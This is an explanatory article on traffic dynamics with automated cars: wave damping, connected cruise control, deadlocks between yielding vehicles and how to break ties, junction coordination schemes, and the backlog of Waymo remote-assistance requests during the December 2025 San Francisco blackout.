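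The penalty leaves out all other drivers. Suppose the automated car slows to let one driver in, and each of the 20 cars behind loses 8 metres. At 30 metres per second, their combined delay is more than 5 seconds, and it rises to about 31 seconds if each car eventually loses the full 46 metres. In another of the simulations, the automated car reversed to block a following car so that the favoured driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their car was courteous to only one human driver and that it is hard to be courteous to everyone.

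Adding the cars behind to the formula would not be enough, because the planner in the simulations looked one second ahead, while the swings that grow along a line of cars last about 25 seconds. The planner would also have to look much further ahead, or use a simple substitute for the later effects, such as a penalty on changes in the car's speed.

*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes a more direct method, in which connected automated cars respond to the vehicles behind them as well as those ahead, so the controller receives feedback about the traffic it affects. The paper suggests that drivers would be less likely to overtake a car whose controller accounts for their interests, but it analyzes only a single lane and leaves overtaking to later work.

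### One controlled car among 21

A car can also help the traffic behind it by not copying the speed changes of the car in front. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a single-lane ring 260 metres round, with 21 cars in two runs and 22 in a third. The drivers were told to behave as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. A stop-and-go wave appeared in every run, and the researchers then changed how one car drove.

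In the first run, a controller held that car at a chosen speed whenever the gap was long enough. As the gap shrank, the controller slowed the car towards its leader's speed, and stopped it if the gap became too short. While the car holds a steady speed, its gain is close to zero, so it can cancel the amplification by all the other cars. But it needs room to absorb changes in its leader's speed. If that speed swings by 1 metre per second either way every 25 seconds, the gap has to grow and shrink by 4 metres, or by 20 metres if the swing is 5 metres per second.

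The best result came at a chosen speed of 7.5 metres per second. Compared with when the wave first appeared, the standard deviation of speed fell from 3.31 to 0.64 metres per second, fuel use fell from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 km, and traffic flow rose by 14 per cent. When the researchers raised the chosen speed by only half a metre per second, to 8, the wave returned and much of the benefit was lost. The controlled car was now set to go faster than the traffic as a whole, so it kept catching up and braking.

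In the second run, an observer gave a trained driver an average speed to hold, and the variation in speed fell by about half. The strategy therefore does not need automation, although few drivers know the average speed of the traffic around them. In the third run, a different controller estimated the average speed from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds. It reduced the variation by 55 per cent and fuel use by 28 per cent, but traffic flow fell by 2.5 per cent.

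These percentages compare the first period with a wave to the best period under control, and Stern and colleagues ran each method only once, so the figures are closer to a best case than an average. The experiment is still unusually good evidence of cause and effect, because in the first two runs the wave weakened when the control began and came back when it ended. The ring made the task easier, since nobody could overtake or enter the gap ahead of the controlled car. Stern and colleagues note that large gaps might encourage lane changes on a multi-lane road.

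### From the ring to the highway

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a test of one controlled car, a Toyota RAV4 using its standard ACC sensors, in dense traffic on a four-lane highway. The variance of speed over the 1.4 km behind the car was 50 per cent lower than in front of it, so the typical speed swing (the standard deviation) was about 29 per cent smaller. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and oscillations reappeared at around 600 metres.

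At 50 km/h and 1,800 cars an hour per lane, 600 metres of one lane holds about 22 cars. On those assumed figures, about 5 per cent of cars would need to be controlled to keep the whole lane calm, roughly the same share as on the ring. Traffic behind the car might have been calmer than the traffic ahead for other reasons, which weakens the comparison.

In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES put 100 controlled cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A central planner sent them target speeds over the mobile network, and each car ran its own speed controller. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, a single car can influence up to 20 surrounding cars. But the university published that figure before the consortium had analysed the data, so it is the researchers' expectation rather than a measured result.

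The project's general goal was to improve the energy efficiency of highway traffic by at least 10 per cent, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). Its energy results rely heavily on models that estimate fuel use from speed, acceleration and road slope, so any error in the models carries over to the estimated saving. The researchers checked their models against a RAV4 on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. A reliable estimate also has to separate the effect of the controlled cars from ordinary day-to-day differences in traffic. That is much harder on an open highway than on a ring track, where researchers can switch a controller on and off.

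### Removing one jam and starting another

In jam-absorption driving, one car tries to remove a particular stop-and-go wave by slowing down well before reaching it. Cars keep leaving the front of the wave while none join the back, so the wave shrinks and disappears. The car arrives as the wave dissolves and then speeds up again.

A car that slows early to absorb a traffic wave can start a new one. Suzuki, Tokumitsu and Nishi (2025), in *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles*, simulated 2,000 cars in a single lane. The lead car stopped briefly and caused a wave. Far behind it, the absorbing car slowed from 22 to about 15.5 metres per second and removed that wave, but a second wave formed behind the absorbing car. Traffic in this model is string stable only above about 20 metres per second. The absorbing car forced the cars behind it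 below that speed, where swings in speed that last longer than about 35 seconds grow.

Suzuki and colleagues cite a field test on the A12 motorway in the Netherlands, where an automatic system lowered the speed limit to remove traffic waves. Second waves followed 7 to 33 per cent of its activations, mainly because more traffic had arrived. The system slowed many cars at once, so these percentages do not apply directly to a single car that absorbs a wave.

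To prevent a second wave, Suzuki and colleagues added five support vehicles, spaced 200 cars apart behind the absorbing car. Each gradually lengthened its time gap from 1 second to 50 seconds. A car with such a long gap can damp swings enough to offset the amplification by the 199 ordinary cars between it and the next support vehicle. With all five in place, no second wave formed.

Compared with jam absorption alone, the remedy saved 109 kg of fuel and lowered an indirect measure of collision risk, but it added 49.3 hours of travel time, or about 89 seconds per car. Total travel time was longer than if nobody had tried to remove the jam. When the support vehicles returned to their normal gap after the jam had cleared, the cars recovered 27.1 of those hours but burned 113 kg more fuel. This cancelled the fuel saving and left the lower collision risk as the main benefit.

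The larger doubt is about the gap itself, which at 15.5 metres per second and a time gap of 50 seconds settles at nearly 800 metres of empty road. The simulation had one lane, so nobody could enter the gap, but on a motorway the cut-in loop would probably begin at once. The simulation also assumed perfect knowledge of the jam and no delays in the cars' sensors or brakes, and Suzuki and colleagues leave field tests to later work.

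### What radio messages add

An ordinary ACC car detects that its leader has braked only after the leader's speed has begun to fall. With connected cruise control, the leader can send its acceleration, or the command its controller has just given, by radio. The simplest way to use this information is to add a term to the earlier rule:

acceleration = earlier rule + k3 × acceleration of the car ahead

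where k3 is between 0 and 1. If the messages arrive instantly, repeating the gain calculation gives a new condition for string stability:

k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2(1 − k3)

Radio offers a third way to make the line string stable. With k3 = 0.7, the right side drops from 2 to 0.6. The original values give 0.624 on the left, so the line is string stable at a time gap of 1.2 seconds with no other change. With k3 = 0.9, a time gap of 0.45 seconds is enough.

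If the messages stop, k3 returns to zero while the gap is still 0.45 seconds, and the peak gain jumps to about 1.6. A wobble of 1 metre per second would grow to 26 metres per second by the seventh follower if nothing limited it. To become string stable again without radio, each car would have to return to a time gap of 2.9 seconds, which at 30 metres per second means widening its gap from 18.5 metres to 92. These increases add up along the line, so the tenth follower would have to drop back by 735 metres. A network fault that stops every car's messages at once is a common-cause failure, and even the cautious response to it would create a large slowdown. Cars could spread that slowdown over several minutes, but they would be following too closely in the meantime.

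Late messages weaken the benefit without removing it. Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous (2025), in *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning*, use the following formula for the shortest stable time gap:

shortest time gap = 2(L + Δ) / (2r·kₐ + 1)

L is the delay in the engine and brakes, Δ the delay of the messages, r the number of cars ahead whose messages the car uses, and kₐ the strength of its response to differences in acceleration. With L = 0.5 seconds, Δ = 0.1 seconds, r = 1 and kₐ = 0.5, the shortest gap is 0.6 seconds. Increasing the message delay to 0.3 seconds raises the gap to 0.8 seconds. Using messages from two cars instead of one, with the 0.1-second delay, lowers it to 0.4 seconds. The formula requires identical vehicles, an equal delay for every message and suitable values for the controller's other settings. Dutta and colleagues used small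 wheeled robots that travel at about 1 metre per second, so motorway speeds would need a separate test.

A newer controller works at a similar time gap. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (Faghihian, Ansari Bonab and Sargolzaei, 2026) reports string stability at a gap of 0.5 seconds, compared with minimums of 0.6 to 1.5 seconds in earlier work. The line of vehicles was unstable at 0.2 seconds.

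Those two results differ very little. Faghihian and colleagues measured stability by dividing the overall size of each car's speed signal by that of the car ahead, and this ratio averaged 0.9999 at 0.5 seconds and 1.0003 at 0.2 seconds. Because the signal includes the car's steady speed as well as its swings, a ratio this close to 1 reveals little about how the swings change. The stability result also comes from simulation. When they put one real electric car among simulated ones, its typical distance error was almost 14 times as large as in the pure simulation. They leave the effect of message delay to future work, so 0.5 seconds is better treated as a target for road tests than as a setting ready for use.

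### When courtesy damps and when it amplifies

How a car opens a gap matters as much as how large the gap is. In the first example, the car opened 8 metres by slowing by 2 metres per second for 4 seconds, but it could open the same gap by slowing by 0.32 metres per second for 25 seconds. This gentler dip contains almost none of the 25-second oscillation that the line of cars amplifies most. In the model, the fifteenth follower then slows by about 2 metres per second at most, compared with 9.6 before. A courteous car is therefore less likely to start a wave if it begins slowing early. At 30 metres per second, it would have to begin 750 metres before the merge, usually before its own sensors could detect the other car. It would therefore need a radio message from that car or from roadside equipment.

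A car with room to spare can let another in without slowing, then rebuild its gap gradually. This disturbs the traffic behind less than rebuilding the gap quickly, but it is riskier for the two cars because they stay close together for longer. At 30 metres per second, a 22-metre gap gives the car behind only about 0.7 seconds to respond if the one in front brakes suddenly.

The effect of a courteous slowdown also depends on the cars behind. It fades if they are string stable, or if one of them has enough spare gap to absorb the dip in speed. If they amplify slow swings in speed, even a small slowdown can grow, especially near a ramp where such slowdowns recur every half-minute or so. If drivers from the next lane keep filling the spare gap, the car that left it starts to cause disturbances instead of absorbing them.

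There is little direct field evidence on courteous driving. The ring and highway tests measured cars that hold a steady speed, not cars that yield. The lane changes that Sun and colleagues studied show how people merge, but not how the effect travels back through traffic. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) comes closer, with a field test that included an on-ramp at Mcity, a test site in Michigan. There, an automatically controlled Audi A3 travelled about 21 per cent further on the same energy than it did with a human driver. That figure covers only the controlled car, so it cannot show whether courtesy calms or disturbs the traffic behind. A direct test would have a car make room at a ramp and would track at least 15 cars behind it, because a disturbance may shrink over the first few cars and then grow.

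## How cars that yield to each other become stuck

Cars that follow one another in a lane already have an order. Where two paths cross or a street narrows, the drivers or their software must decide on the spot who goes first. If each side yields to the other, they deadlock. Longer gaps and quicker responses smooth traffic within a lane, but they do not prevent this.

### Why the same rule gives the same answer

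The two cars in the introduction that meet at a narrowed street are stuck because their situation is symmetric. Each car's sensors detect the same scene in mirror image, and both cars run the same software, so both yield. The opposite rule, "go unless the other car is already going", also fails, because both cars start at once. To get past each other, the cars have to differ in some way, or someone outside them has to choose which goes first.

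Real scenes are never perfectly symmetric, but small differences may not be enough to prevent deadlock. If one car starts a tenth of a second before the other, and each needs half a second to detect movement, both are moving before either can react. Cars with different software may also get stuck. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) notes that a symmetric layout can force controllers into deadlock even when they respond with different strengths.

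Larger groups can get stuck in a circle. At a crossroads where everyone gives way to the right, four cars that arrive together each wait for the one on their right. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSafe*, define deadlock as a circle of this kind and describe software that searches for one. It first picks out cars that have stood still for some time with no red light or stop sign to explain it. It then draws an arrow from each stalled car to every road user whose intended path overlaps with the car's. Because a stalled car may have no current plan to move, the software uses the path the car was planning just before it stopped. A closed loop of arrows is a deadlock, whereas in an ordinary queue the arrows all lead to the car at the front, and everyone can go once it does.

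### The freezing robot

A car that plans ahead can also get stuck. In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless movements, according to the definition quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024).

Some planners predict where each person nearby might go, treat those areas as unavailable and search for a path through the rest. The further ahead they predict, the less certain the predictions are and the larger the areas become. In a dense crowd, the areas merge and leave no path through.

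*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier research that even perfect prediction of each person's path would not be enough to keep a robot from getting stuck in a crowd. People get through a crowd because others make room for them. A planner that assumes people will move the same way whatever the robot does cannot plan for a gap that will open only when the robot approaches. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore built a planner that predicts how the robot and the people will avoid each other, and studied navigation in dense crowds over 488 runs. Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, concludes that a model of cooperation is critical for moving through such crowds safely and efficiently.

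Suppose two cars with the same planner wait at opposite ends of a 40-metre stretch of street that is too narrow for them to pass each other. At 5 metres per second, a car needs 8 seconds to drive through. If the planner assumes that the other car could enter at any time during those 8 seconds and would not react to anything, it will never find a safe moment to start. If it predicts that the other car will stay put, both cars make the same prediction and start. A planner that models how the other driver would respond lets a single self-driving car move among people who give way, but two cars using that model can still clash because each may predict that the other will yield.

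Freezing is the extreme case, and robots can also perform poorly without it. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one test in which a robot performed three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. The paper also gives the example of an automated car that creeps across an intersection.

### The arithmetic of breaking a tie

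Chance can make two identical cars act differently. Suppose that in each time step every waiting car moves with probability p, independently of the others. If exactly one car moves, the others let it through. If none or several move, they all stop and try again. With n cars, the probability that exactly one moves is

np(1 − p)^(n−1)

because any of the n cars can be the one that moves, and the other n − 1 must all stay. For two cars, this is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.18 at p = 0.1. The average number of steps needed is 1 divided by this probability, so the bolder pair needs 2 steps and the more cautious pair about 5.6. If each step lasts 2 seconds, that means 4 seconds compared with 11. After ten steps, the bolder pair is still stuck in about one tie in a thousand, and the cautious pair in about one in seven.

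The longer wait adds some safety. Both cars start at once, heading for the same space, with probability p², which is 0.25 for the bolder pair and 0.01 for the cautious one. Before a tie is resolved, the bolder pair makes an average of 0.5 of these false starts and the cautious pair about 0.06. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore makes the wait almost three times as long but reduces false starts to a ninth.

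Waiting cars settle a tie fastest when each starts with probability 1/n in each step, where n is the number of cars waiting. If ten cars each start with probability 0.5, exactly one starts in only about 1 per cent of steps, because several nearly always start together. With a probability of 0.1, exactly one starts in 39 per cent of steps.

Identical fixed timers may never resolve the tie, because both cars start and stop together every time. Random waits work better. Suppose each car waits a random time between 0 and R seconds, and needs d seconds to detect that the other has started. The probability that the second car detects the first before starting itself is (1 − d/R)². With d = 0.5, this is 77 per cent for R = 4 and 88 per cent for R = 8, but the average time before the first car starts doubles from 1.3 to 2.7 seconds. The waits must also be independent. If two copies of the software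 start their random-number generators from the same value, they choose the same waits every time.

### Ways to agree on an order

Letting cars go in order of arrival is simple and familiar from four-way stops. It fails when cars arrive so close together that each may judge the other to have been first. Chandra and Manocha (2021) add in *GamePlan* that impatient drivers have a reason to go out of turn. Two cars from the same fleet could instead compare vehicle numbers by radio and let the car with the lower number go first. This always breaks the tie between them, but it does not resolve a tie with a human driver or another company's car.

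Human drivers often inch forward to show that they mean to go. An automated car can do the same, and the tie ends if the other side understands and waits. But each failed attempt leaves less space between facing cars. If both creep half a metre before stopping, ten failed attempts bring them 10 metres closer together, perhaps so close that one has to reverse. Other road users may also take the creeping for hesitation, and *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* classes it that way.

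Chandra and Manocha's method, GAMEPLAN, uses driving style to set the order in which cars cross a junction. Software observes the cars for 5 seconds and scores each one's aggressiveness from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. The car with the highest score goes first. The mathematics comes from the auctions search engines use to sell advertising. A car that clears the junction after t seconds earns a time reward of 1/t. Each car's score is multiplied by its reward, and the best order is the one that gives the largest total across all the cars.

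For example, suppose two cars have scores of 3 and 1, and whichever goes first clears the junction after 4 seconds and the other after 8. Letting the aggressive driver go first gives a total of 3/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. The reverse order gives 1/4 + 3/8 = 0.625. If both scores are 2, either order gives 0.75, so the formula doesn't determine which car should go first.

The proof that GAMEPLAN avoids deadlock assumes that no two scores are the same, which is a serious limitation for identical automated cars. Chandra and Manocha expect ties to be rare and break them at random. Ties probably would be rare among human drivers, but two cars running the same software may drive so similarly that measurement noise decides which has the higher score. If each car calculates the scores itself, they may disagree about which score is higher. If each car tosses its own coin to break a tie, the probabilities above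 apply again. To avoid these problems, one shared program has to do the scoring or toss the coin.

A method that rewards aggressive drivers might also encourage everyone to drive aggressively. Chandra and Manocha argue that drivers would not gain from this, because an earlier turn carries more risk, which their formula treats as a payment. But drivers don't pay money for a turn as advertisers do in a search auction, so the argument holds only if the extra risk deters them as much as the formula assumes.

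GAMEPLAN lets more aggressive drivers go first. In simulations where each driver had a 50 per cent chance of being aggressive, the collision rate was 0.8 per cent with GAMEPLAN, 15.9 per cent when vehicles went in order of arrival and 37.8 per cent when the order was arbitrary. The simulations favour GAMEPLAN because they assume that aggressive drivers will not wait their turn. With ten vehicles, GAMEPLAN's deadlock rate was 0.2 per cent. The road trial was only a demonstration with three drivers. One pair merged smoothly using GAMEPLAN's order. A different pair, driving without it, both stopped, and the more aggressive driver moved after 8 seconds.

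*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system in which a computer at the junction, called the intersection manager, decides when each car may enter. An approaching car radios the manager its expected arrival time, speed and size. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the manager reserves them and confirms. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. No car may enter without a reservation. Simultaneous arrivals cause no tie because the manager handles requests one at a time.

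The early versions still got stuck because each car had to cross at a constant speed. Cars that slowed down after a refusal then crossed slowly, held their tiles for longer and caused more refusals, until traffic locked up. A car that must travel 25 metres to clear a junction needs 2.5 seconds at 10 metres per second, but 12.5 seconds at 2 metres per second. Dresner and Stone let cars accelerate inside the junction and stopped granting constant-speed crossings to cars arriving at less than 10 metres per second.

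Another fault let cars further back in a lane block the one at the front. They expected to speed up, so they reserved tiles that the front car needed, although they could not pass it. The manager now estimates each car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After refusing a car, it also refuses any car in the same lane that it estimates is further away, until it grants a request from that lane. A car standing at the line has an estimated distance of zero, so once it is refused, the cars behind it cannot reserve tiles before it does.

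A lost message cannot cause a crash under this system, because a car without a confirmation stays out of the junction. The same rule keeps every car out if the manager stops working. The system also needs equipment at every junction it controls, so it doesn't help on a narrow street or in a car park that has none.

### Careful separately, stuck together

Wang and colleagues tested several of these ideas in a simulator, using 46 routes on which two to eight automated cars had overlapping paths. They first added ARGUS, an existing safety program that checks one car's planned path and takes over if it predicts danger. With the driving program UniAD, ARGUS cut collisions from 142 to 25 but doubled deadlocks from 9 to 18. With another driving program, VAD, collisions fell from 133 to 26 and deadlocks rose from 1 to 16. Each car avoided danger by yielding, and nothing determined which one should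 go first.

The paper's own system, CoSafe, uses a roadside computer that receives every participating car's plan and overrides only the unsafe plans. It chooses a set of paths that do not conflict and keeps a record of which car has priority, so that the order does not flip from one moment to the next. The table shows the results for a third driving program, TCP, including results for simpler ways of choosing paths at the roadside computer.

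| Method | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| No safety program | 21 | 4 |
| ARGUS, one car at a time | 10 | 6 |
| CoSafe with random pauses | 26 | 8 |
| CoSafe with priority by expected arrival | 18 | 2 |
| CoSafe with each car's best path chosen separately | 82 | 1 |
| CoSafe with paths chosen together | 2 | 1 |

The random pauses of up to 2 seconds did worse than no safety program. The scenes included merges and lane changes, where the cars are often still moving. Pausing there changes which car arrives first but doesn't keep their paths apart, which may explain the result. The tie-breaking arithmetic applies to cars that have stopped and can safely try again.

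When Wang and colleagues switched off the search for deadlocks and stalled cars but kept the checks for collisions and stop signals, collisions stayed at 2 and deadlocks rose to 9. A safety program that checks only for crashes can therefore create standstills that it cannot detect. Using a mixture of three driving programs on the same route did not solve the problem either, producing 6 deadlocks without CoSafe and 2 with it.

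Some deadlocks remained because the cars were already too close for any forward path to work. CoSafe, like most automated driving software, has no option to reverse, so it instructed every car to stop. CoSafe also depends on messages arriving on time and cars following its instructions. When instructions arrived half a second late, TCP's collisions rose from 2 to 6 and its deadlocks from 1 to 3.

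### What happened in three Waymo incidents

In 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis kept neighbours of a San Francisco car park awake by honking at one another. Randol White, who lived next door, told the Los Angeles Times that the honking had gone on at all hours for two weeks (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*). Waymo found that its cars were honking when another vehicle reversed towards them, a feature meant to prevent low-speed collisions. A spokesperson said the feature had worked well in the city, but the company had not expected it to operate so often in its own car parks (heise, *Honking in parking lots at night*). Waymo changed the software.

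The honking shows how a sensible response for one car can become a nuisance when the cars around it are programmed the same way, though it was not a deadlock. heise describes chain reactions, but by the company's explanation, many cars reversing in a small space would be enough to cause the honking, even if no honk set off another.

On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo said that two of them, both unoccupied, had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn, and that its roadside team later drove them back to the depot (California Insider, *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). The third car came upon the other two and stopped, and the street cleared after someone backed one car out of the way (Jalopnik, *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*).

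We can only guess why the first two cars stayed put. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* suggests that reversing might have been illegal there, or that the software might require cars to wait for an employee after any contact. If the second explanation is right, the first two cars were waiting for staff and the third was waiting for those two to move, so the cars were not stuck yielding to each other.

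The Miami Beach standoff, which the Miami New Times reported in August 2026, looks more like a tie. A 21-second video shows two Waymo cars stopped at an intersection while traffic builds up behind one of them, until one turns right. The newspaper could not establish when the standoff happened, and Waymo had not replied to its questions. A timer, a random delay, advice from a remote assistant or a change in the surrounding traffic could each have freed the car, but the video does not show which one did.

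### The case for more assertive cars

Waymo's cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand the service in busy parts of San Francisco. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Staying behind the truck would obey the rule against crossing the line but break the rule against obstructing the road.

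The objection to assertive driving is that it saves time for passengers and the traffic behind by leaving pedestrians and other drivers less room for error. A man told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front on a crossing. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, which makes the order of arrival less reliable for other drivers. These are individual accounts and do not show that injuries have increased. Waymo reports that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do, but that figure does not separate driving before the change from driving after it.

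Yielding can also shift risk to other road users. In Denver in August 2026, a Waymo stopped for a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb, away from any marked crossing. The van behind it stopped in time, but the next car hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports that the drivers of the van and the car had minor injuries. The police cited the car's driver, so the Waymo was not necessarily wrong to stop.

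Assertiveness can end a standoff with a human driver if the human gives way. Between two copies of the same software, assertiveness acts like raising p, so ties end sooner but both cars start at once more often. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, choosing each car's best path without considering the others' choices cut TCP's deadlocks from 4 to 1 but raised its collisions from 21 to 82. Assertive cars that meet still need a way to agree on who goes first.

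## What happens when many cars ask for human help at once

A remote assistant can resolve a standoff between two cars when their software cannot, as long as few other cars need help at the same time. A power cut or a large crowd can leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes.

### From the car's doubt to the human's reply

In February 2026, Senator Markey's office opened an inquiry into how seven companies use remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its trucks follow a remote assistant's suggestion only when it is safe. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply describes each step of a request for help.

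A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. Waymo's system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the assistant to suggest a path around an obstacle. The assistant studies the scene, answers, and returns to a pool to await another car's request. The car checks the answer against its own sensor data and can delay or reject it, although Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation casts doubt on whether cars always ignore dangerous advice.

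The car keeps control while its request is open, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers. But Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, says that a car that asks about a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant replies. So in a blackout, requests that cars might otherwise have resolved themselves stay in the queue.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The 70 include the senior team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so not all are free for routine questions. At one minute per request, 70 people could keep up only if each car asked less than once every 43 minutes on average.

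A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. The whole exchange, including the assistant's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A San Francisco supervisor later questioned whether the city should rely on people in the Philippines during an emergency. The distance matters little for transmission time, because a half-second round trip is short compared with a queue of several minutes.

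### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage began at 1.09 pm, peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers, according to figures from the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported by Smart Cities Dive.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, but sometimes they first asked an assistant to confirm that they should go. The post reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

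According to Waymo's filing, the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, around nightfall, requests for help rose well above their usual level. The filing does not explain the timing. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

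*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) states that the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2.20 pm, had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic so that other crews could get in. Later, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car at 5.46 pm, nine minutes before the suspension.

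The city counted 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, because a company that stops taking passengers still has to clear cars already stopped in junctions. SFMTA considers its figures an undercount, since staff prioritized emergencies over paperwork, and acknowledges that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

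Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo's staff. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers knew which cars were blocking ambulances and fire engines, but while on hold they couldn't tell Waymo which ones to free first.

At a state hearing on 9 January, Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed in a filing that 829 of its cars had driven in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

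Of the rest, Waymo says its staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a 2 March hearing by San Francisco supervisors. SFMTA has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which cannot be right if only 829 cars were there.

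Waymo cautions that its total includes stops in ordinary congestion. The total is also a poor measure of how badly the cars obstructed traffic, because a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once. At the minimum of two minutes each, the stops would add up to 53 hours of standing cars. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### How a backlog grows

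Suppose that 800 cars each meet a dark traffic signal every 3 minutes and ask for help 40 per cent of the time. About 107 requests arrive each minute. If 70 assistants each take a minute per request, they answer 70 a minute, and the backlog grows by about 37 a minute. After ten minutes, about 370 cars are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait more than five minutes.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cars that get stuck behind the waiting ones and ask for help too. Let B be the backlog, r the number of new requests per minute from dark signals, s the number of answers per minute, and b the number of further requests that each waiting car causes per minute by blocking others. Then

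rate of change of B = r − s + bB

If the backlog starts at zero, after t minutes it is

B = (r − s)(e^(bt) − 1) / b

If each waiting car causes one further request every ten minutes (b = 0.1), the backlog reaches about 630 after ten minutes instead of 370. This is amplifying feedback, because a longer backlog grows faster.

The equation is too pessimistic later on, because a car that stands waiting meets no new dark signals. In this example, each moving car sends 0.133 requests a minute, so each car that stops removes that many. A waiting car can also block only cars that are still moving. Both corrections multiply the requests by the share of the 800 cars still moving:

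rate of change of B = (r + bB)(1 − B/800) − s

| Assumptions | Backlog after 10 minutes | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Constant requests, no blocking | 370 | grows steadily |
| Constant requests, with blocking | 630 | grows faster and faster |
| Waiting cars send no new requests, no blocking | 200 | levels off at 275 |
| Waiting cars send no new requests, with blocking | 280 | levels off at about 420 |

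The levelling off does not help other road users. Without blocking, requests do not fall to what 70 assistants can answer until 275 cars are standing at junctions, and with blocking, more than half the fleet stands still.

In the corrected equation, each waiting car adds b requests a minute by blocking others and removes r/800 by not driving. While the backlog is small, it speeds up its own growth only if b is larger than r/800. With the invented numbers, b is 0.1 and r/800 is 0.133, so blocking makes the queue much longer but does not make its growth accelerate.

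A fleet can run smoothly for hours and then fail with little warning after a modest rise in requests. If 70 assistants receive 63 requests a minute at random, and each takes about a minute, with some variation, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of only two to three seconds. At 75 requests a minute, the assistants cannot keep up and the queue grows.

### What may have happened in San Francisco

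The hypothetical fleet meets dark signals far more often than Waymo's real fleet did. Waymo's cars made 7,000 crossings at dark signals between the start of the outage and the suspension of service, an average of about 24 a minute. The hypothetical fleet, at 267 a minute, would pass 7,000 in 26 minutes. If Waymo's crossings had been evenly spaced, 70 assistants taking a minute for each could have confirmed them all.

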